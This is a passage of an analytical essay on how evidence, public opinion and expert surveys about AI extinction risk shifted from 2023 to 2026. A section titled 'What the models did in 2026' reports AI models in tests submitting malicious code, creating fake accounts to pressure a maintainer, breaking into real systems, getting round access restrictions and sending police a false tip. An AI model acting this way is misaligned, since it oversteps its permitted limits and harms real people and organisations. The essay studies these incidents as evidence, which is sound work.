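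El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, made the most systematic case against the warnings. El Louadi divides the feared path to extinction into three steps: AI starts to improve itself at an accelerating rate, becomes far more intelligent than people, and pursues aims lethal to them. According to El Louadi, nobody had observed any of these steps by the end of November 2025. Experiments in self-improvement made modest gains over one or two rounds and then levelled off. Human researchers had devised every major advance in model design, and progress rose smoothly with the amount of computing power companies bought. El Louadi answers the common objection that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence by arguing that 60 years of absence "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism of near-term existential catastrophe".

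El Louadi agrees with Sacks about the warnings but is not an accelerationist. El Louadi's main complaint is that talk of extinction distracts governments from unemployment, biased software and the power of a few large companies, all of which El Louadi wants them to regulate. These politics make it hard to dismiss the conclusion as lobbying.

Conservation of expected evidence supports the form of El Louadi's argument. How far the absence of rapid self-improvement should lower people's credence depends on how likely they were to have seen it by now. Suppose someone with a credence of 0.20 thinks there was a 5% chance of seeing it by November 2025 if the risk is serious, and no chance if it is not. Its absence takes them to

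0.20 × 0.95 / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.19 / 0.99 = 0.19.

If they had thought the chance was 50%, their credence would fall to 0.11. Most of the 60 years are therefore very weak evidence, because nobody expected the computers of 1985 to redesign themselves. The strength of the evidence depends on how much the warnings had led people to expect by 2025.

Some of El Louadi's supporting evidence is weaker. On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for AI models, yearly gains fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, although research spending had grown nearly fivefold. El Louadi reads this as diminishing returns, but gains on any exam shrink as scores approach 100%. Harder tests show a different trend. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, the best score rose from 2% to 24% with OpenAI's o3 model and was about 41% by the end of 2025, according to Epoch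 AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

### What the warnings had predicted

Few of the famous warnings of 2023 gave a date for disaster. Neither the open letter calling for a six-month pause nor the one-sentence statement on extinction included one. Most of the dated predictions that can be checked come from other years, and they are more often about what AI will be able to do than about what harm it will cause.

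*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an online scorecard from AI Forecast Ledger, lists five forecasts that had come due, four of which were wrong. In 2016 Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because AI would outdo them within five years. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei expected it to be writing 90% of code by then, and Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. All four forecasts overestimated how soon AI would advance, but none was a warning of catastrophe. Still, Hinton, Amodei and Altman all signed the 2023 statement, so anyone who trusted it because of its signatories should trust it slightly less. The change should be small because the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably worse than average.

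*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives AI manipulation of elections as an example of a risk that many people thought was imminent but that did not materialise. This failed prediction is a reason to distrust other predictions about AI's effects on society, but it has little to do with whether people can keep control of advanced AI.

The most important 2023 warning to include a timeframe was Amodei's. He told Congress that July that most people lack some of the knowledge needed to carry out a large-scale biological attack, and that AI might supply it within two to three years. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) came close to testing this. In the summer of 2025, the study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus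 from its genetic sequence. Half the participants, chosen at random, had the internet, and the others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with some of the safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

The models may have helped a little. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks and usually got further through the steps, though both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. The researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

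Amodei's warning had therefore not come true for novices after two years. The trial can't show whether it had come true after three, because the models had improved a great deal by then. It also doesn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist who lacked one or two pieces of knowledge.

Other dated predictions came true. The one successful prediction in AI Forecast Ledger's count was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later resigned from OpenAI, published a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with Kokotajlo about the danger, call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. This record supports his judgement of how fast AI will improve but counts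 against his judgement of its effects on the world, and AI risk depends on both.

The deadlines for some predictions have not passed. In 2023 Leahy was "not even sure" that humanity would survive the decade, and Hinton expected AI smarter than people in five to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute that humanity had "about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines. That period ends around 2027, but it is hard to imagine what would prove the forecast wrong.

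The central warnings are conditional. In a 2023 TED talk, Yudkowsky said that "an actually smarter and uncaring entity" would find ways to kill everyone, and his later book with Soares is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Stuart Russell told MIT Technology Review that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Events up to 2026 could not refute such claims, because nobody had yet built an AI far more capable than people in every important respect.

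Critics are right to find it frustrating that this claim can't be tested yet. For the same reason, people who make it should not cite each impressive new chatbot as confirmation. Events can still provide indirect evidence. There would be more reason to doubt the claim if models did what people wanted more reliably as they became more capable, and more reason to believe it if they became harder to restrain.

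The proposed limits on computation are harder to classify. A proposal to regulate models above 10²⁵ FLOPs doesn't imply that every such model will cause disaster, just as a speed limit doesn't imply that every faster car will crash. Weiss-Blatt, writing in Techdirt, nevertheless treats the limits as failed prophecies that anything above them would bring doom. Her criticism is fairer to people who wanted outright bans, since they must have thought that models above the line had some real chance of being dangerous. Many such models have now done no great harm, so these people should conclude that the danger, if there is one, begins higher up. Anyone who keeps moving the line up without ever becoming less worried about the next model is letting no evidence count against their belief.

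### Progress outran most forecasts

Sacks and Sriram Krishnan made a testable claim about speed. If AGI was not imminent, progress after GPT-5 should have been slow, or at least no faster than most people expected.

AI progressed faster than most people forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, but only slightly. What they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

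Todd was more optimistic about progress than most forecasters, but his forecast was still far too low. In August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had scored 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Their revenue also undermines El Louadi's claim that an investment bubble was hiding "lagging revenues".

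AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. When Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, the critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a Millennium Prize problem that its AI had found.

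Epoch AI's comparison is a useful check on Todd's because it shows that forecasters did not always miss. Its median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on FrontierMath and reasonably close on most other tests, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking ability. So some well-informed people had a good idea of how fast AI was improving in 2025, but they most underestimated its progress in hacking, the skill that caused the greatest alarm in 2026.

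Most forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on employment or the size of the economy by late 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, since they argue that a new ability affects society only through a long chain of causes, which gives people many chances to intervene. Their theory does not depend on slow progress, and they warn in one heading that readers drawn to it by disappointment with GPT-5 may have misunderstood it. They agree with Russell on this point but disagree with him about the danger.

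The superforecasters have generally given AI risk a lower probability than AI researchers have. Their errors count against those estimates, just as the failed predictions of Hinton and Altman count slightly against the 2023 statement. To the extent that the superforecasters gave lower probabilities because they expected powerful AI to arrive slowly, their estimates deserve less trust than they did in 2025.

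### What the models did in 2026

Speed says little about whether AI will stay under control. Several incidents in 2026 gave more direct evidence.

In July the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the usual safeguards. The model was supposed to attack a simulated network. AISI (2026) reports that in the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

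One explanation is that the model thought everything was part of the exercise, as it often wrote in its reasoning. But Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that its reasons for thinking so were invalid. When they re-created the exercise, the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

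Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes milder cases. Claude models ran commands on a server through a flaw in its software, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. One model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the site marked the tip as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic considered the real-world impact of the cases minimal. It called most of them "persistence", meaning that a model unable to complete a task as given got around an obstacle instead of stopping.

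Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) draws the reassuring conclusion that, in earlier break-ins, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models seemed to be trying to finish their assigned tests rather than pursuing goals of their own. In one case, a model noticed that it had strayed into an unrelated company's account and stopped.

This is less reassuring than it sounds. The usual argument for AI risk requires only that a very capable system pursue some goal, possibly one that people gave it rather than an ambition of its own, and treat human restrictions as obstacles. In August, Anthropic's own *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed the break-ins partly on "motivated reasoning" and on a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This is a small version of the behaviour that people warned about.

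The incidents are still a small version of what the warnings described. The most serious ones happened in hacking tests, where evaluators had asked the models to attack something and had removed safeguards that ordinary users face. No one has reported that any of the models resisted being shut down, and people regained control without difficulty. The incidents are decent evidence that current models don't reliably respect limits, but weaker evidence about whether people could permanently lose control of such models.

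The incidents can also be read in light of Rohit Krishnan's argument in Freethink that engineers make technology safe while they build it, because nobody would buy a car that turned right when the driver steered left. The response to the incidents partly fits this. Anthropic changed its training, and both it and OpenAI paused some work on models over safety concerns, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic also reports substantial progress on an older problem, in which models resorted to blackmail in simulated offices, although its researchers still find other worrying behaviour in new simulations. But engineers can learn from a failure only if they notice it and survive it, and the two sides disagree about whether the method will work for AI far more capable than people.

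Anthropic has already taken months to notice an incident involving one of its own models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to the systems of a real company or organisation in January 2026, and that Anthropic did not discover this until August. In February, unaware of the incident, Anthropic judged the risk that its models would contribute to catastrophe through sabotage to be "very low but not negligible". The models it had tested included Opus 4.6, which showed some susceptibility to misuse, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026).

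The low rating may still have been correct, since one break-in during a test is far less serious than a catastrophe. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found only three other incidents as serious, which suggests such incidents are rare. But the company made its judgement without knowing about a relevant failure, and it has a commercial interest in judging its own products safe. The rating and the biology trial also covered only current models, whereas AI risk mostly concerns later ones. Both are good evidence that AI was not about to cause a catastrophe in 2025 or early 2026, but few of the conditional warnings had said it was.

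### Timing, control and GPT-5

The chance of losing control of AI by a given date depends on how likely sufficiently powerful AI is to arrive by then, and how likely people are to lose control of it if it does. Fast progress is evidence about the first. If a model solves a famous problem in mathematics, powerful AI may be closer than people thought, but the solution isn't evidence about whether the model's successors will be controllable.

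Suppose that just before the release of GPT-5 someone had a credence of 0.40 that AI far beyond human ability would arrive by 2040, and of 0.20 that people would permanently lose control of it if it did. They put the chance of losing control by 2040 at 0.40 × 0.20, or 0.08. They think a disappointing GPT-5 had a probability of 0.4 if such AI will arrive by 2040 and 0.6 if it will not. Their credence in arrival falls to

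0.40 × 0.4 / (0.40 × 0.4 + 0.60 × 0.6) = 0.16 / 0.52 = 0.31,

and the chance of losing control by 2040 falls to 0.06.

Someone who lowered their credence in losing control of AI by 2040 to 0.06 because of GPT-5 will, by late 2026, have seen AI pass most forecasts. If they think this was three times as likely if powerful AI will arrive by 2040 as if it won't, their credence in arrival should rise to 0.57 and their credence in losing control to 0.11, which is higher than before GPT-5 came out. If they ignored the year after GPT-5, they would still be at 0.06, about half of what their own assumptions require.

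None of this changes the figure of 0.20 for losing control. Anyone who lowered it because GPT-5 was disappointing should have restored it without waiting for the events of 2026, since a chatbot's bugs are almost no evidence about whether people could control a far stronger system. The incidents of 2026 may be a reason to raise it. If they were 1.25 times as probable assuming people would lose control as assuming they would keep it, the figure rises from 0.20 to 0.24, and the chance of losing control by 2040 rises from 0.11 to 0.14.

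Timing and control are partly linked. If making AI safe takes years of research, faster progress leaves less time for it and raises the chance of losing control. Some of the safety advocates who spoke to MIT Technology Review were relieved in 2025 to think that powerful AI was further off, which makes sense only if they expected to use the extra time. A person who accepts this should have become somewhat more worried about control when progress sped up, but their expectations about timing should have changed much more. A sceptic who thinks that engineers learn safety mainly by building better models could argue that faster progress was a reason to worry less about control.

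### Whether the evidence moved with attention

If attention fell because the warnings had failed, the evidence about AI should have become more reassuring over the same period, which can be checked.

| Period | Attention from governments | Speed of progress | Signs about control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to July 2025 | Fell | Rose | Mixed: no disasters, but harmful actions in simulations |
| August to December 2025 | Stayed low | GPT-5 disappointed, but test scores kept rising | Mixed: much the same |
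| 2026 | Low at first, then rose | Beat most forecasts | Worse: break-ins and other unsanctioned actions |

In 2024 and the first half of 2025, governments were losing interest even as the evidence for short timelines grew stronger, since AI was improving faster than it had before 2024, as Todd notes. The evidence about control gave some support to both sides. People who had expected AutoGPT or its successors to cause serious damage had good reason to worry less, and some did for that reason. But this change in the evidence was too modest to explain the collapse of official interest between the Seoul and Paris summits.

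The reaction to GPT-5 can't explain the shift either, because it came too late. The Paris summit was six months before the model's release, and five of the six official reversals had at least begun by then. Officials who said in August 2025 that events had refuted the warnings were giving a new reason for a policy they had already adopted. GPT-5 may have helped keep attention low that autumn, and it was reasonable for people to change their minds about timing because of it until the next year's results came in.

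In 2026 attention and the evidence moved in the same direction. Mythos's capabilities alarmed officials in the spring, the incidents started becoming public in July, and public alarm surged in September. Some of that alarm was therefore a response to evidence, unlike most of the earlier fall in attention, so giving the rebound more weight than the fall is not necessarily a double standard.

They should not count the same evidence twice, however. Someone who has already raised their credence because of the incidents should add very little for the public alarm that the incidents caused, since they have already counted much of the evidence behind it. They should also allow for companies finding more incidents when they search harder. The break-in by the early version of Opus 4.6 happened in January 2026, a month before governments in New Delhi adopted a declaration without the word "risk". Nobody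 in New Delhi could have known about the break-in, so part of what changed between January and September was how much people knew about the models' behaviour, not the behaviour itself.

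## What the public, the press and searches show

People can keep worrying about something they no longer discuss, and polls give some idea of whether the public stayed worried about AI after 2023. The surge of public alarm in September 2026 suggests that the public had been calm before it. People who say AI risk lost acceptance after 2023 often assume this, as did the podcast that asked in March 2026 why everyone had stopped talking about the apocalypse.

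### A dip and a recovery

Most surveys of opinion on AI cover a single point in time, according to the research publication Our World in Data. The best series of polls on extinction comes from the polling company YouGov, which has asked Americans since April 2023 how concerned they are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth".

| Date of survey | People asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
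|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

Public concern fell for a time, then recovered. It was still 43% in November 2023 (YouGov, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*) but 36% a year later (MarketingProfs, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*). YouGov (2025) then recorded a rise between March and June, and YouGov (2026) put concern at 45% the following spring. In surveys of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a seven-point drop or a nine-point rise.

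The lowest reading came seven weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, so his administration's hostility to AI safety can't have caused the drop. In the spring of 2025, after Vance's speech in Paris, public worry was rising while official interest stayed low. By the week after the podcast, public worry was within a point of its April 2023 level. The claim that the public lost its fear of AI after 2023 is true of 2024 but not of most of the time since.

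The first survey asked about a pause in AI development just before the extinction question, and mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics suspected that this had made respondents more worried. YouGov therefore moved the pause question to the end of the second April survey, added eight other possible causes of extinction, and let respondents say that extinction by AI was impossible. The result was again 46%.

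The second survey also gives a reason not to take such figures literally. AI came fifth of the nine causes, far behind nuclear weapons at 66%, and a quarter of Americans were concerned about an alien invasion. Only 43% were concerned about humanity ending at all, fewer than were concerned about AI ending it, which is inconsistent because extinction from any cause is at least as likely as extinction from AI. YouGov attributes this to people being more likely to say they are concerned when a cause is named. The level of concern is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous people think AI is, but changes in the level are still informative if the question stays the same.

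### Concern and probability

People can worry a lot about a danger they consider unlikely, as many parents do about kidnapping, so some pollsters ask about likelihood separately. In April 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 Americans how worried they were about AI and how likely they thought extinction was within 10 years and within 50.

Surveys asking how likely AI is to wipe out humanity have produced very different answers. In YouGov's second survey of April 2023, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. The Yahoo News survey of October 2025 found 53%. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026 in which only 27% called extinction by AI likely. Concern was slightly higher in spring 2026 than the summer before, so it seems unlikely that half the people who thought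 extinction likely in October had changed their minds by June. Differences in wording and in who was asked probably account for most of the gap, so the three figures don't show a trend.

Jain's survey also asked voters for their two most important issues. Only 6% named AI, and 25% of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but didn't name it. So nearly everyone who expected AI to end humanity had at least two issues they cared about more. Some may have thought extinction was far off, or that voting couldn't prevent it. But many were probably giving a quick answer to a question they had barely considered, rather than reporting a credence above 0.5.

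For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and mental health as a problem. The researchers also tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Extinction was the least effective theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the most effective. The researchers want to mobilise the public against AI's dangers, so the result was inconvenient for them.

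### Liberals moved and conservatives did not

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, compares opinion then with opinion in 2023. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%.

Liberals and conservatives lived through the same three years of new models, failed predictions, summits and break-ins. If both groups had judged the danger only from these events, their views should have moved in the same direction, though perhaps by different amounts. They didn't, so something else must have affected at least one group, but the comparison can't show which. Liberals may have overreacted, or conservatives may have ignored real evidence, and neither side can settle this by appealing to its own view of the danger.

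Some of the change may also come from people switching political labels. A person who came to distrust technology companies between 2023 and 2026, for example, may have started calling themselves liberal for that reason. But a 19-point rise would require a great many such people.

The partisan split over AI in general is recent. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports on a June 2025 survey. That October, Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. Democrats became clearly more pessimistic than Republicans about AI's effect on society between YouGov's August 2025 survey and the one from spring 2026.

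| Date | Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | AI's effects on society will be negative | 43% | 47% | 45% |
| March–April 2026 | AI's effects on society will be negative | 51% | 44% | 41% |
| March–April 2026 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 52% | 38% | 48% |
| July 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 68% | 65% | 56% |
| September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 45% | 29% |

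In spring 2026, the two parties were only four points apart on extinction itself, a gap that could easily be chance with 300 to 400 people in each group. The July figures come from YouGov, and the September figures from its *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Because the questions differ, the table doesn't show exactly when the parties split over extinction. Party is also not the same as ideology, and liberals may already have been well ahead of other Democrats in the spring.

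In 2023, forecasters gave a 20% chance that, by 2030, one party's supporters would be at least twice as likely as the other's to call AI a top priority. By September 2026, Democrats were 1.8 times as likely as Republicans to say AI's risks are very serious. Calling the risks very serious is different from calling AI a top priority, but the 20% estimate now looks low.

One possible cause is elite cues, the signals people take from political leaders they support about what to think of an issue. From January 2025 Republicans had a president who revoked safety rules and a vice-president who mocked "hand-wringing about safety". Concern among conservatives hardly changed, so these cues don't seem to have reduced it, but they may have kept it from rising as much as everyone else's. They may also have made liberals more worried, by making them suspicious of an industry that was courting a president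 they opposed.

Liberals and conservatives also read about different dangers. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to identify and classify the harms described in 31,252 articles published by outlets in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Right-leaning American outlets gave the most prominence to malicious misuse of AI, and left-leaning ones to social, economic and environmental harm. Readers who mostly hear about misuse may conclude that the right people need the best AI, while those who mostly hear about lost jobs may conclude that nobody should be building it so fast. But the articles all predate the split, so they can at most show that the conditions for it already existed.

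Trust is the explanation with the most direct support. In message tests, Engagious (2026) told people to worry about catastrophic risk because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found the argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Suppose a liberal and a conservative both start with a credence of 0.20 in AI risk. The liberal thinks such warnings are twice as likely if the danger is real, and moves to 0.33. The conservative thinks company heads would issue them almost as readily if the danger weren't real, a likelihood ratio of 1.05, and moves to 0.21. Both updates follow the rules of probability. The two people disagree about whether the speakers are reliable, and a poll of their concern mostly measures that disagreement.

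Experience with AI doesn't obviously explain the split, because in April 2023 the people who used AI tools most were the most afraid of extinction. More recent polls would fit the idea that familiarity with AI reduces fear. YouGov (2026) found in February that Republicans trusted AI more than Democrats did, and YouGov (2026) found in March that 28% of very conservative Americans used it regularly, compared with 18% of very liberal ones.

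### The Coxon resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, accusing the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported the account. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development.

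*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many* (Lichtenberg 2026, Fortune) compares Coxon's post with earlier warnings. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which reached about one million. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg concludes that the post's reach and "the political ground it landed on" were new, but that its argument was not obviously so.

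Anger about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, did much to make the public receptive to warnings about AI. Americans had been evenly divided about data centres until February and March 2026, when a majority turned against them. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77% of respondents worried that data centres would raise electricity prices. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction. Hinton did not have such a receptive audience in May 2023, when most people were still amazed by ChatGPT.

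Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In a cascade, people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and so repeat it to others. This can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of people who saw Coxon's post is almost no evidence of whether Coxon was right. Nor did everyone who saw the post necessarily agree with it. Hubinger's estimate is equally good evidence of what a well-placed researcher believes, however many people read it.

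Even if Coxon's argument was old, listeners had better reasons to believe it than they'd had in February. Between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's, the Mythos model had alarmed governments, AI models had broken out of their test environments, and more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked the American government to support tools for pacing development. Electricity bills may also have won Coxon more listeners, but unlike these events, they have no bearing on AI risk.

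Several pollsters ran surveys that month. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow development but not stop it. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* cites a figure of 63% from that poll. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), apparently describing the same poll, says that about two-thirds saw a "moderate risk", a term some people might use for a 5% chance. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described rising worry after the week's warnings.

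The highest figure came on 30 September, when Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. This is not comparable with YouGov's 45% from the spring, because it is much easier to agree that something could potentially threaten survival than to worry that it will end the human race.

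In September, 53% of respondents told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, little changed from March, before the alarm. The widely discussed warning had thus barely affected people's general view of AI. Many were already uneasy in July, when 63% told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly.

Asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, the danger Coxon had warned about. Most people (74%) had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Distrust can make people more or less worried about AI, because someone who thinks Altman and Amodei are dishonest may dismiss their warnings or may be horrified that such people are in charge.

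### News stories and searches

Many people remember coverage of AI extinction peaking in 2023 and declining afterwards. They may well be right, but nobody seems to have published a count that tracks stories about extinction or loss of control in the same outlets from before the 2023 statement until late 2026. Allaham and his colleagues came closest in scale, but they studied which harms different outlets emphasised, and their articles stop in October 2024. They could also retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they selected, partly because of paywalls, so their sample leans towards free news sites.

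Search data avoid one problem with polls, which is that people may tailor their answers to please the pollster. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout, despite the 2023 statement and the Bletchley summit. On this measure, public attention never rose much, so it had little room to fall. However, Google reports search interest relative to a peak, not as a number of searches, so a modest rise can look flat on a chart that includes a more popular term. Frightened people may also have searched for something else, such as the name of a scientist they had just seen on television.

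Searches for "AI regulation" rose from near zero in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on a teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. The cause of that rise is fairly clear and unrelated to extinction. A wider jump in Google searches about AI between June and August 2025 is harder to understand. The suicide reports and OpenAI's release of GPT-5, both in August, came too late to have started it. Google may have changed how it samples or groups searches, or automated programs may have made some of them. Taken at face value, the data would show a surge of public interest in the same summer that some people were calling the subject dead. Searches could also fall for unknown reasons, so a decline after 2023 would deserve the same suspicion.

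### What mass opinion is evidence of

A large sample doesn't by itself make a poll strong evidence about AI risk. If each of the 20,810 people in YouGov's first survey had judged the danger independently, with a 0.51 probability of being right, the majority would have been right 99.8% of the time. But applying that reasoning to different polls gives contradictory results. The 54% who didn't say they were concerned in April 2023 would make it nearly certain that AI is safe, while Quinnipiac's 73% would make the opposite nearly certain.

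The calculation fails because the judgements aren't independent. Hardly any respondents have tested a model for deception or read the research on whether people can control one. They rely on the same few scientists, company heads, politicians and news stories, so the combined judgement of 20,000 respondents is about as reliable as those sources. Someone who already knows what the scientists and company heads believe would therefore learn little more from a poll.

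A few results hint that informed people worry more. In December 2024, 49% of Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, against 36% overall. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, against 37% of people who never used them. But people who say they know a great deal about AI may overestimate their knowledge. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), based on a survey of 5,154 people, found that using AI seems to raise people's confidence much faster than their knowledge.

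Age may also explain part of the pattern. In 2023, 60% of adults under 30 feared extinction by AI, compared with 30% of those 65 and older. The gap was about as wide for extinction from any cause. If frequent users of AI tools are mostly young, their fear may have little to do with what they have learned from using the tools.

People can see some of AI's effects for themselves, such as whether it is taking over work in their office, so their opinions about jobs deserve more weight. But watching a chatbot draft letters doesn't show them whether anyone could control a far more capable successor. Public opinion therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of AI risk, whether worry rises or falls. Someone who sensibly gave little weight to the 46% who were worried in April 2023 should barely lower their credence because the figure was 36% in December 2024, and the polls of September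 2026 shouldn't raise it much.

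## What AI researchers believed while politics shifted

AI researchers' opinions are better evidence than public opinion of whether belief in the danger weakened while governments were losing interest. Measuring a change requires asking similar researchers the same question before and after the political shift, which hardly anyone has done.

### Steady estimates in the year of the rise

AI Impacts surveyed researchers shortly before and shortly after attention rose. In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, it emailed about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 738 (17%) replied, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, it wrote to researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals and offered them $50 each.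 There were 2,778 replies (15%), according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

Respondents to both surveys were asked to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst outcome was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare the two surveys' answers with each other and with those from a similar 2016 survey.

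| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share who put it at 10% or more | – | 48% | 38% |
| Share who wanted society to give safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Year by which such machines have a 50% chance of being feasible | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

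AI risk became respectable in 2023 without researchers as a group becoming more worried. The median stayed where it was, and the share of pessimists fell. Surveying more conferences probably doesn't explain the drop, because Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the added conferences held similar opinions to the rest. Respondents expected powerful machines 13 years sooner than those surveyed the year before, but they answered the question about outcomes on the assumption that such machines would exist, so an earlier arrival didn't have to change their answers.

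The median researcher had put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% since at least 2016. In 2023, more of the worried researchers spoke publicly and more people heard them. Someone who became more worried that year because "the experts have come round" was therefore wrong about what had happened. Learning of the researchers' estimate for the first time in 2023 could still be a good reason to raise one's credence, but anyone who had read the 2016 survey already knew it.

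The median can miss small changes in opinion because people like round numbers. Many researchers could move from 4% to 6% in private and write 5% both times. The mean is more sensitive to changes among pessimists, and it fell by about a third. The two surveys therefore support the conclusion that researchers did not become more worried, but not that their views stayed the same.

### Wording and the people who reply

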